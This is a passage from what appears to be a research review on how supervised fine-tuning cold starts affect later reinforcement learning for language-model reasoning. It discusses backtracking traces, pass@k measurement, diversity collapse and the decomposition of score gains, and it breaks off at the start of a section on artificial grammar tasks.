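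The team had a language model count four behaviours in the traces: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working from the target towards the given numbers). Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. Even Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, seldom backtracked.

To test whether these behaviours made the difference, Gandhi and colleagues gave the models a cold start on Countdown traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each set of 1,000 training examples showed backtracking alone, backtracking with one of the other behaviours, or all four together. After SFT on these sets, both models improved substantially under reinforcement learning, and Llama matched or exceeded the original Qwen. In the model trained on all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent and the other two less frequent.

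Longer traces alone did not help. When the team filled the traces with placeholder tokens or left them empty, Llama finished at 30–35%, about the same as without a cold start. Empty traces also made Qwen stop using the behaviours it already had.

Traces that ended in wrong answers worked as well as a set that included correct ones. A failed Countdown attempt can still contain sound arithmetic, comparisons with the target and returns to an earlier step, and reinforcement learning later rewards the attempts that the checker marks correct. SFT alone has no such correction, which may be why Chandra's team, who stopped after SFT, found correct Countdown traces much more useful than wrong ones. Their model and data were also different, however.

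Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the four behaviours help cause the improvement during reinforcement learning. Placeholder text is a weak control for that claim because it removes all reasoning, not just those behaviours. Their pretraining experiment is better evidence. They had a model rewrite web pages about mathematics as questions, thoughts and answers, then continued Llama's pretraining on either a set with many of the behaviours or a set with few. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the set with many matched Qwen, while the other improved little. All of these scores are for Countdown, so they don't show that the behaviours help with other tasks.

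Pang and colleagues tested a cold start on 16 benchmarks from six subjects. Adding 10,000 mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1 before mixed-subject reinforcement learning raised the final average from 55.1 to 57.7 for Qwen3-4B and from 41.9 to 47.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama again gained more, but nearly half of its gain came from one benchmark on predicting a program's output, where its score rose from 23% to 61%. Such a large jump on a single test may reflect a change in how the model gives its answers more than a change in its reasoning.

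### How much backtracking to include

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and eight kinds of puzzle. Reinforcement learning without a warm-up raised the model's score from 19.9% to 71.2% on List Functions, which requires inferring a rule from examples. The score on logic-grid puzzles rose only from 25.4% to 26.5%, and the Sudoku score stayed at zero.

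The team then collected traces from these trained models, used them for SFT on a fresh copy, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Scores rose modestly on nearly all the puzzles. This warm-up relied on an earlier reinforcement learning run, so it took more compute than the SFT alone. The team also couldn't use it for Sudoku, because no model had produced a correct solution to copy.

For three of the puzzles, the team wrote programs that generate traces with a set number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last valid step. In Arc-1D, the model must work out how a row of coloured cells changes and apply the same change to a new row. These are Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's scores after reinforcement learning, in per cent.

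| Puzzle | No warm-up | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 23.4 | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Countdown | 47.9 | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Sudoku | 0.0 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracking in the warm-up. The best amounts for Arc-1D and Countdown were the same in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, and one backtrack was also best for the newer Qwen3.5-2B on Countdown. But three puzzles are limited evidence for a rule about difficulty. The zeros in the Sudoku row look more like failed training runs than an effect of the number of backtracks, since the two other models scored above 20% with one backtrack and with ten.

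The column without a warm-up is more informative. On Countdown, a cold start on flawless solutions lowered the final score by nine points compared with no cold start. This fits Wei and Kim's theorem, in which a model learns nothing about leaving a dead end from shortest paths. Traces with three backtracks lowered it further, possibly because SFT also trains the model to make the three wrong turns in each trace. On Arc-1D, flawless solutions raised the final score from 23% to 90%. The program that generated those traces used hand-written transformation rules, so the model probably learned the rules from the traces, which has little to do with backtracking.

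An experiment on school competition mathematics is harder to interpret. A 0.5-billion-parameter model finished at 25.7% after a warm-up with one backtrack per trace and at 20.8% after a warm-up with no backtracks. But the traces without backtracks were the benchmark's own reference solutions, while a stronger language model had rewritten the others. Ren's and Chandra's experiments suggest that the change of style alone could affect the result.

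Reinforcement learning could not repair the cold start when Cai and colleagues paired each question with the trace and answer of another question. The reward stopped improving after 60 to 80 updates. Valmeekam's maze models had learned despite swapped search logs, but their training data still gave the correct path for each maze. In the puzzle experiment, the answers were mismatched too, so SFT taught the model to ignore the question. Such a model hardly ever succeeds, which leaves reinforcement learning with almost no correct answers to reward.

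### Better after SFT, worse after reinforcement learning

Developers often start reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint with the highest score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, using hundreds of models and more than a million GPU-hours. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a linear fit on the scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after GRPO.

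Repetition is one cause, since eight passes over a set of traces gave better SFT scores than two but clearly worse scores after GRPO. Ren's team had found that eight passes helped transfer, but the team did not train those models further, so the best number of passes for a model released straight after SFT may be a poor choice for a cold start. Some repetition still helped in most of Kang's experiments, where two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after GRPO.

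Easy examples can mislead in the same way. SFT on the shortest traces raised scores fastest, but models trained on a random selection had higher final scores. With Qwen3-4B-Base, almost every SFT set raised the score before GRPO, but many led to a lower final score than running GRPO directly on the base model. Chen, Tu and colleagues found much the same for vision-language models. Kang's team limited all text to about 8,000 tokens, which may have been too short for some models that had learned to write long traces.

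The team proposes two better predictors of the final score. One is validation loss, which is the SFT loss on traces held out from training. It rises when a model starts to memorise its examples, even while benchmark scores keep improving. The other is pass@64 after SFT. The table gives each predictor's Spearman rank correlation with the final score, where 1 means the predictor puts the checkpoints in the right order.

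| What varied between checkpoints | Model | Pass@1 after SFT | Validation loss | Pass@64 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

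Validation loss cannot compare sets of different examples, because some text is harder to predict. Pass@64 works for both kinds of choice. The mixed-group formula suggests this is because pass@64 counts the problems on which GRPO has at least an occasional success to reinforce.

Each row's correlations rest on only 10 to 17 SFT recipes, because the team ran GRPO several times per recipe and kept the best result. Final scores are also harder to predict than the order of the recipes. For Mistral in the second row, pass@1 explained 29% of the variation in final scores, pass@64 explained 57% and validation loss explained 79%, all with wide error margins. The tables leave out Qwen3 because its final scores were too close together.

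### Weighting the examples for reinforcement learning

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals when they kept the examples fixed and changed the SFT loss (*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*). They compared 19 models on logic puzzles. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the loss that gave the best score after SFT gave the worst score after GRPO. Pass@k at large k did not always predict the ranking after GRPO either, so Kang's predictor may be less reliable for comparing training methods than for comparing data.

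Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between SFT and reinforcement learning. Suppose a teacher writes "try induction" and follows it with an argument that the student would almost never produce. SFT makes the student more likely to write "try induction", but during reinforcement learning the student has to continue on its own and doesn't produce the teacher's argument.

Their method, PEAR, gives such openings less weight in four steps.

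1. For each token in the teacher's trace, divide the student's probability for that token by the teacher's. Call this ratio Δ_t.
2. Limit each ratio to between about 0.92 and 1.35, so that no single token dominates.
3. Give the token at position t a weight G_t, the product of the ratios for all the tokens after it, with a small discount for distance.
4. Multiply the ordinary SFT loss for that token by G_t, treating the weight as a fixed number.

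In symbols, for a trace of T tokens,

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\Delta_j, \qquad \gamma = 0.999$$

If the next 50 tokens all have the minimum ratio and the trace then ends, the weight is about 0.02, so the token before them has almost no effect on training. A further limit keeps the weight itself between about 0.00005 and 148.

PEAR's weight for each token depends on the rest of the trace and leaves out the token's own ratio. Compared with ordinary SFT, PEAR raised mathematics scores after GRPO by 3, 3, 5 and 5 points for four sizes of Qwen3. Weighting each token by its own ratio instead changed them by +1, −5, −1 and −6 points.

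The method also worked when the logic puzzles used for SFT came from a different collection than those used for GRPO and the final test. The figures below are final scores in per cent.

| Base model | GRPO only | SFT, then GRPO | PEAR, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.8 | 13.1 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0 | 49.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

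For the larger models, having any cold start mattered much more than the choice of weights. The traces came from the finished Qwen3-8B, which had learned to reason from larger Qwen3 models.

The paper's largest gains in mathematics seem to come from PEAR damaging the model less than ordinary SFT, which damaged it badly. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, PEAR raised the final AIME 2024 score from 1% to 14% and MATH-500 from 36% to 72%. DeepSeek reported 28.9% and 83.9% for the same model before any of this training, though possibly with a different token budget. The discount may also be a problem for long traces, because on its own it cuts the weight of the first token in a 5,000-token trace to under 1%.

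### The lowest score before, the highest after

*Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest reversal. It compares two ways to use worked solutions that are too short to count as reasoning traces. In next-chunk reasoning, the model reads part of a solution, reasons about what comes next, and earns a reward if it predicts the next token or sentence. The simpler alternative is to mix the short solutions into the cold start.

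The team trained every version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 152,000 long traces, and all but one also on 421,000 short solutions from the same mathematics website. Every version then went through the same GRPO stage. The scores are averages over six sets of competition problems.

| Training before GRPO | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Long traces only | 48.9 | 59.0 |
| Short solutions, then long traces | 48.5 | 51.7 |
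| Long traces, then next-token reasoning | 50.8 | 64.2 |
| Long traces, then next-sentence reasoning | 51.2 | 63.6 |
| Long traces and short solutions mixed | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The mixed version scored by far the worst before GRPO and the best after it. Next-chunk reasoning used more than 60 times as much compute as SFT on the same short solutions. Adding next-chunk reasoning between the mixed SFT and GRPO brought no further gain.

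Tang and colleagues attribute the mixed model's low starting accuracy to format. The model was trained on two kinds of answer, so it sometimes skipped its reasoning or gave the result in an unexpected form. During GRPO, the share of answers in the right format rose quickly, and accuracy rose with it. The poor format did not stop the model from learning because GRPO learns from groups that contain both successes and failures. With 16 attempts per problem, even a 5% success rate produces such a group 56% of the time.

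Format explains the low starting score but not the high final one. The team thinks the short solutions added mathematical knowledge, which a later stage of SFT on long traces partly erased. On 100 problems from the short-solution set, the mixed model scored 68.6% after GRPO, compared with 59.2% for the model trained on the two kinds of data in sequence. Both had trained on these problems, so the gap may partly reflect memorized answers. The team also tried only one mixing ratio. Even so, the result changes how to read Ren's finding that short human solutions lower a model's scores, because Ren's team measured that drop with no reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

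### What a successful run says about its cold start

If the reward rises during GRPO, the cold-started model must have solved some of the training problems some of the time. We can infer little else from the rise, because better format, useful habits and new knowledge can each raise the success rate enough for learning to begin.

The final score is a better basis for comparing two cold starts than the gain during reinforcement learning, provided that both runs use the same problems, number of attempts and token budget. Tang's mixed model gained 43 points during GRPO, but part of that gain came from answers it had previously failed to present properly. The comparison also needs a run from the base model, because reinforcement learning alone did better than some cold starts on Countdown and with Qwen3-4B.

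A higher final score doesn't show what the cold start taught. Gandhi's placeholder traces rule out length as the explanation on Countdown, and a cold start that demonstrates only where to put the answer could rule out format in the same way. Failed runs are just as hard to interpret, because the problems may have been too hard, the attempts too similar or the token budget too small. Software faults have also lowered some published scores for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Sampling the cold-started model many times on each problem before reinforcement learning would at least show which problems it could already solve.

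## What repeated sampling and a breakdown of the score reveal

Researchers test whether training gives a model new abilities or only draws out existing ones by sampling the model many times on each problem, before and after training, and looking for problems it solves only afterwards. Kang and colleagues used the same measurement to choose SFT checkpoints, but most of the debate over it is about what reinforcement learning adds to a model and whether imitation adds something different.

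### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts and see whether any is correct, but for a single problem this gives only a noisy yes or no. Researchers usually make a larger number of attempts, n, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong attempts. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and gets two right, and k is 5. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts, 56 contain only wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 0.67, but that shortcut is too low on average. The estimator is unbiased as long as n is at least k.

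The estimate can still be noisy. Several of the experiments below estimate pass@256 from exactly 256 attempts, so a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model solves a problem on 0.4% of attempts, then nearly half the time it will solve the problem in one of two batches of 256 and fail in the other, even with no training in between.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by RLVR without a cold start. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models did better, one of them by nearly 30 points. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics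 questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

The trained models could no longer solve some problems that their base models could, and on AIME 2024 nearly every problem that a trained model solved was one its base model could also solve. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its attempts more varied, recovered only a little of the loss. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently and adds no new reasoning patterns.

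How much this matters depends on how many attempts are realistic in practice. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. If training raises its success rate per attempt to 60%, its pass@1,024 on that problem rises only from 64% to nearly 100%. But someone with no checker to pick out the one good attempt would say that the model couldn't solve the problem before training and can now. The crossing curves are therefore good evidence about where the trained model's solutions came from, but weaker evidence that training gave the model nothing of practical value.

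### Distilled models behave differently

Yue and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's traces. Its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every k they tried. They take this as a sign that a student model can learn new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher.

This is the most favourable evidence so far that a cold start can teach something new, but it rests on one pair of models, and comparing them at equal k ignores that distilled models write far more per attempt. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, SFT on long traces raised the average length of a science answer from 1,000 tokens to 9,000. If the ratio is similar here, 256 distilled attempts use as much text as about 2,300 attempts by the base model, and nobody has compared the two models using equal amounts of text.

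Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, examined the traces to find the cause of the difference. They compared a public base model with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, by SFT on R1's traces, and by SFT followed by reinforcement learning, at three sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model made 256 attempts at every problem in three sets of competition mathematics. A program grouped similar attempts, measuring similarity by the short runs of characters they shared. The number of groups is an estimate of how many different solutions a model writes.

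Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of groups of wrong solutions, but also reduced the number of groups of right ones. SFT increased the number of groups of right solutions and left the wrong ones in place. Matsutani and colleagues think this explains the usual pipeline, in which the cold start adds correct solutions and reinforcement learning then removes errors.

The result for reinforcement learning is convincing because the number of groups fell even though the models became more accurate and so had more correct attempts to sort. The result for SFT is less certain. SFT also made the models more accurate, which would add groups even if the variety of solutions stayed the same. The traces also became much longer, so two attempts that use the same method have more room to differ in wording. The dispute is over whether SFT teaches new methods or only new ways of writing up old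 ones, and a count based on shared characters can't separate the two.

### Lucky guesses

A checker that reads only the final answer counts lucky guesses as correct, and these become more likely with more attempts. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right at least once in eight tries with probability 1 − 0.75^8, or 90%. Open questions are harder to guess, but many attempts can still succeed by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A base model with more varied wrong answers would gain more from this than a trained model that keeps repeating the same one.

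To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the traces that reached the right answer on the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test. Guessing therefore probably isn't the main cause of the crossing, though the AIME sample is tiny.

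In 2025, Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They report that RLVR looks better on this measure than on ordinary pass@k. Reading hundreds of long traces per problem by hand is impractical, so a language model has to judge the reasoning. The chance that it wrongly accepts at least one attempt grows with k, just as the chance of a lucky guess does. If a model guesses the right answer in 25% of attempts and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of those guesses, the chance of at least one false success in 256 attempts is 72%. The stricter measure therefore helps at moderate k but needs a very accurate judge at large k.

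### Gains hidden by losses

A model's total score can fall even while it learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of old ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that standard RLVR makes such losses likely. With eight attempts per training problem, a single success suggests a success rate of about 12.5%. At that rate pass@256 is already practically 100%, so further training on the problem can't raise it. The training still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which can make rarer ones disappear. The team calls this overtraining.

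Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 epochs on about 7,500 competition problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The team then followed individual problems from three benchmarks. Before training, the model failed 265 of them in all 256 attempts and solved the other 711 at least once. After training, it solved 38 of the 265 and no longer solved 152 of the 711. Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that RLVR does extend what a model can solve, but that larger losses hide the gains.

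Their own analysis of sampling noise weakens the first half of that conclusion. If training changed nothing, a problem solved once across the two batches of 256 attempts is equally likely to have been solved in either batch. If it was solved five times, all five successes would fall in the trained model's batch only 3% of the time. Of the 38 gains, 21 had one correct attempt and only three had five or more. Of the 152 losses, 32 were problems that the base model had solved at least five times. So the losses are well established, but most of the individual gains could be luck. Sampling another 256 attempts from the base model would show how many apparent gains luck produces.

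A training experiment gives somewhat better support. The team updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on both reported benchmarks. GRPO would get no training signal from eight failures, but this run used a fixed reward of −1 for every wrong attempt, which made each failure less likely and its alternatives more likely. Some of these problems are also within the model's reach, since a problem that it solves within 256 attempts 99% of the time still produces eight failures in a row 87% of the time.

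A full training method built on this idea matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but the gains on three of them were only 0.0 to 0.4 points. The gain on the fourth, AIME 2025, was 10 points, or three problems. The scorer also accepted a response if any boxed answer in it was correct, so a model that boxed several answers got several guesses per attempt. The safest conclusion is that much of the loss at large k is avoidable.

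In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) separated gains from losses by varying the training problems. They sorted competition problems by how often the starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solved them, then ran GRPO on the easy ones, the hard ones or the full set. The table shows pass@128 as a percentage.

| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
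| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy problems only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard problems only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems avoided most of the loss, but its gains of 1.1 and 0.2 points are too small to prove much (0.2 points on MATH-500 is one problem). Extending that run from 512 to 2,048 updates was more informative. Overall pass@128 declined because the model was forgetting easy problems, but it kept rising on problems the starting model had never solved.

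Some of that rise is due to chance, because a few problems with no successes will be solved by luck when researchers try them again. But luck would help the model trained on all problems just as much, and that model gained far less on the same problems. The comparison is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can make new problems solvable when training concentrates on hard ones.

The team calls a model's underlying tendency to keep relying on what it learned first "primacy bias", and uses it to explain why studies disagree. A well-trained model has a lot to forget in school mathematics, so the losses outweigh the gains, whereas the gains show up in the total score on unfamiliar tasks, where it has little to forget.

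### Longer training and a curriculum

*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) is the best-known case of such gains. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for about 2,000 updates on a mixture of tasks that included mathematics, code and puzzles, and reported that the set of problems the model could solve grew. The starting model had already learned from R1's traces, so the experiment follows the usual pipeline of fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The gains on unfamiliar puzzles also agree with evidence from artificial tasks that reinforcement learning can build new procedures.

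In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report larger gains from a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. They repeated the same steps in each of three rounds.

1. Make 256 attempts at every training problem.
2. Choose 20 to 43 problems that the model solves rarely or never, and fine-tune it on a teacher's traces for them.
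3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that is hard enough to be useful but still gives some successes.

Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a starting model failed a problem in all 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable.

Every round begins with what amounts to a very small cold start, although the title credits reinforcement learning. The team didn't test the teacher's traces without the GRPO that followed, so the gain may come from the traces, from GRPO, or from the combination.

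The starting scores are a bigger problem. The team measured DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B at 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt and at 16.7% on AIME 2024 with 256 attempts. DeepSeek reported 86% on AIME 2024 for the same model with a single attempt. The model normally writes very long traces, so it probably scored this low because its attempts were cut off, but the paper doesn't report a token budget. If so, training that only taught the model to answer sooner would look like a large gain in what it can solve.

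Some of the counts are also inconsistent. The paper lists 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, but the model's benchmark scores imply 53. The method may work well, but we can't tell from these figures how much it extends a model's abilities.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Pass@k can't distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that runs out of tokens. To address this, Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, splits the gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing, the gain from answering within the token budget; reliability, the gain from being right more often once finished; and reach, the gain from solving problems the starting model could not solve.

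Leave reach aside for a moment. Let f be the share of attempts that finish within the budget, and a the accuracy of those that do. An unfinished attempt scores zero, so pass@1 is f × a. The change in the score is then exactly the sum of two terms:

$$F = (f_{\text{after}} - f_{\text{before}})\; a_{\text{after}} \qquad\qquad P = f_{\text{before}}\,(a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}})$$

F is the finishing term and P the reliability term. Suppose training raises the share of finished attempts from 60% to 90% and accuracy once finished from 70% to 72%. The score goes from 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.0% to 0.90 × 0.72 = 64.8%, a gain of 22.8 points. The finishing term is 0.30 × 0.72, or 21.6 points, and the reliability term is 0.60 × 0.02, or 1.2 points. A reader who saw only the two scores might think that the model had become a much better mathematician, when almost the whole gain came from stopping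 in time. (The formulas give the small overlap between the two changes, 0.6 points here, to finishing. Giving it to reliability would make the split 21.0 and 1.8.)

For reach, each model makes eight attempts per problem. Let U be the set of problems on which the starting model finishes all eight and gets every one wrong, and let U′ be the same set for the trained model. With n problems in total,

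$$\text{reach} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{q \in U} s_{\text{after}}(q) \;-\; \sum_{q \in U'} s_{\text{before}}(q)\right)$$

where s(q) is a model's pass@1 on problem q. The first sum is what the trained model scores on problems the starting model failed. The second is what the starting model scores on problems the trained model failed.

The subtraction corrects for luck. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, so even if training changed nothing, some problems will look newly solved. About as many will look newly failed, and the two sums cancel on average. Suppose that out of 100 problems, the starting model fails every attempt at five, and the trained model scores 25% on each of those. The trained model fails every attempt at four others, on which the starting model scores 25% each. Reach is then (1.25 − 1.00)/100, or 0.25 percentage points.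 So that the three parts add up to the whole gain, Yang computes finishing and reliability on the problems outside U and adds the subtracted sum back to reliability.

### Twenty models before and after reinforcement learning

Yang applied this split to 20 public models trained by reinforcement learning, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and to the model each one started from. Every starting model already wrote long reasoning traces because its developers had trained it on them. DeepSeek had distilled most of these starting models from R1. The study therefore measures what reinforcement learning adds after imitation. If the cold start had already enabled a model to solve many new problems, the starting score would include that gain and the split would not show it.

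All 20 training recipes used competition mathematics, and the main test was a set of 300 physics problems. The table gives some of the physics results in percentage points, measured with a token budget at or near the training limit. The parts may not add up exactly to the totals because of rounding.

| Trained model | Token budget | Attempts finished | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
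| ProRL v2 (1.5B) | 8,000 | 45% → 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0.0 | +17.8 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek (1.5B) | 16,000 | 82% → 98% | +6.3 | +3.2 | −0.3 | +9.2 |
| DeepMath (1.5B) | 24,000 | 94% → 99% | +2.5 | +5.2 | +0.7 | +8.4 |
| QuestA (1.5B) | 24,000 | 98% → 81% | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Skywork-OR1 (32B) | 24,000 | 98% → 97% | −0.9 | +4.7 | +1.3 | +5.2 |

ProRL v2, a longer-trained successor to the first ProRL model, has the largest gain of the five, and all of it comes from finishing more attempts. Its negative reliability is misleading because the newly finished attempts are mostly on harder problems, which lowers the average accuracy of finished attempts. The same kind of selection affected the counts of self-corrections in the quantum field theory experiment. On problems that both models nearly always finish, ProRL v2's reliability rose by 2.3 points. In QuestA, the model became more accurate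 but also wrote longer answers, many of which hit the limit, so the total obscures both changes.

Across the recipes, which part of the score grows depends largely on the token budget. At 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the starting models often ran out, finishing within the budget accounted for 82% of the change in score. A larger budget gives the starting model most of the same benefit without training. On problems where the trained models had gained from finishing at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and their starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on those problems.

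In 16 of the 20 pairs, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its attempts. Reliability rose in all 16, by 3.2 points on average. Physics made up at most about 1% of the training data in nearly all the recipes that state their mixture, so a gain in reliability on physics after training on mathematics is generalisable in the sense used so far, even though the model solves no new kind of problem. The gain is modest, and part of it comes from grading. In a random sample of 40 problems on which the trained model was right more often, 12 pairs of solutions differed only in the form of the answer or in how the checker had graded it.

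For the other 28 problems, a language model looked for the step that made the trained model's solution correct. It judged a step decisive in 26 cases, and a second search found that step in the starting model's attempts in all 26. The starting model's wrong attempts also contained the step, but in 17 cases they didn't carry it through. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the models better at completing solutions they could already start.

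### Problems that only the trained model solved

Reach averaged 0.3 points over the 20 pairs. No pair exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four test sets, which also included MATH-500, 276 recent contest problems and 671 harder physics problems.

Reach is a net figure, so it could be small even if each model solved many problems that the other couldn't. At 16,000 tokens, the smaller pairs produced 392 cases in which only the trained model solved a physics problem and 457 in which only the starting model did. Yang individually checked 144 cases in which only the trained model succeeded.

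For 121 of the 144 apparent discoveries, the starting model made 56 more attempts at each problem and solved 87. Of the remaining 34, the difference disappeared with new samples in 22, nine reflected only the form of the answer, and three were real. The other 23 cases, taken at each recipe's training limit, were checked by reading the traces, without the extra attempts, and two were real. In total, five of the 144 held up, or 3.5%. Two of the five came from ProRL v2, which fits Liu's view that long training on varied tasks matters, but two problems are too few to confirm it.

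The check complements the work on overtraining, where 21 of 38 gained problems depended on one correct attempt. When only one model solves a problem, more sampling usually removes the difference. The check doesn't contradict Nguyen's result, because most of the 20 recipes trained on a broad mixture of problems instead of concentrating on the hardest.

### How far the definition of "unsolved" carries

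Eight attempts are very few for concluding that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two thirds of the time. Problems the model could sometimes solve before training can therefore count as new, which should inflate the gross number of discoveries. The extra attempts in the 144-case check corrected for this. But eight attempts also miss rare successes after training. If training raised the success rate on a problem from zero to 2%, the trained model would still usually fail all eight. Yue and colleagues used hundreds of attempts for this reason.

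The requirement that all eight attempts finish has a larger effect. If the starting model gets seven attempts wrong and runs out of tokens on the eighth, the problem doesn't count as unsolved, and any later success is credited to finishing or reliability. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain in most recipes and about a third where the token budget was tight. For ProRL v2, counting them as unsolved would raise reach from zero to 6.7 points. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of those the trained models got right, so a shortage of tokens doesn't explain all the failures.

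The choice of problems also limits what the study could find. The main physics set contains only problems that another 8-billion-parameter model solved at least sometimes, which leaves out the hardest. The larger physics set has no such filter, and reach on it ranged from −0.6 to 1.8 points. The four recipes with the highest reach on the main set all used models with 7 billion parameters or more. Strict grading accounts for some of their reach, since a more lenient judge cut the 32-billion-parameter model's reach from 1.3 points to 0.4. It is still unclear whether larger models gain more reach. The 20 pairs share only seven starting models, so they are not 20 independent tests.

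Yang also tried to add knowledge directly, in a small GRPO-style run on an 8-billion-parameter model. The model received the missing physical setup for physics problems it almost never solved, for instance as a hint in the prompt or as a teacher's full derivation. None of the methods that could be evaluated clearly beat plain reinforcement learning on new problems, and training with the teacher's derivations scored 5 points lower. Cai, Fang and colleagues, in contrast, report gains from a few dozen teacher traces per round. But most versions of Yang's run used a single random seed and none went beyond 60 updates, so it mainly shows that supplying the right knowledge doesn't guarantee that a model will use it on new problems.

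The same split could be applied to the cold start by comparing the base model with the fine-tuned one. The finishing term would often be negative, because base models write short answers and SFT on long traces makes many attempts run into the length limit. The early dip in the science scores of Ren's 14-billion-parameter model would probably be mostly a loss in finishing. The model's net gain by the end of training would have to come from reliability or reach, and telling those two apart would require sampling the base model repeatedly on the newly solved questions.

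## Artificial tasks in which every step can be checked

Sampling a model many times can't show whether a solution is new to it, because nobody knows everything in its pretraining data. If a model solves a geometry problem only after reinforcement learning, its pretraining data may still have included a web page with the same trick. Invalid steps are also hard to spot in natural problems, because a trace can include one and still end in the right answer.

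For an artificial task, researchers invent a small set of rules. This lets them know what the model learned beforehand and use a program to check each step against the rules.

### A language with twenty letters

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) is the most closely controlled study. It uses an invented grammar in which each of 20 letters has one to three possible replacement strings. Replacing a letter with one of its strings is called an expansion, and replacing the string with the letter is called a contraction. The experiment has four parts.

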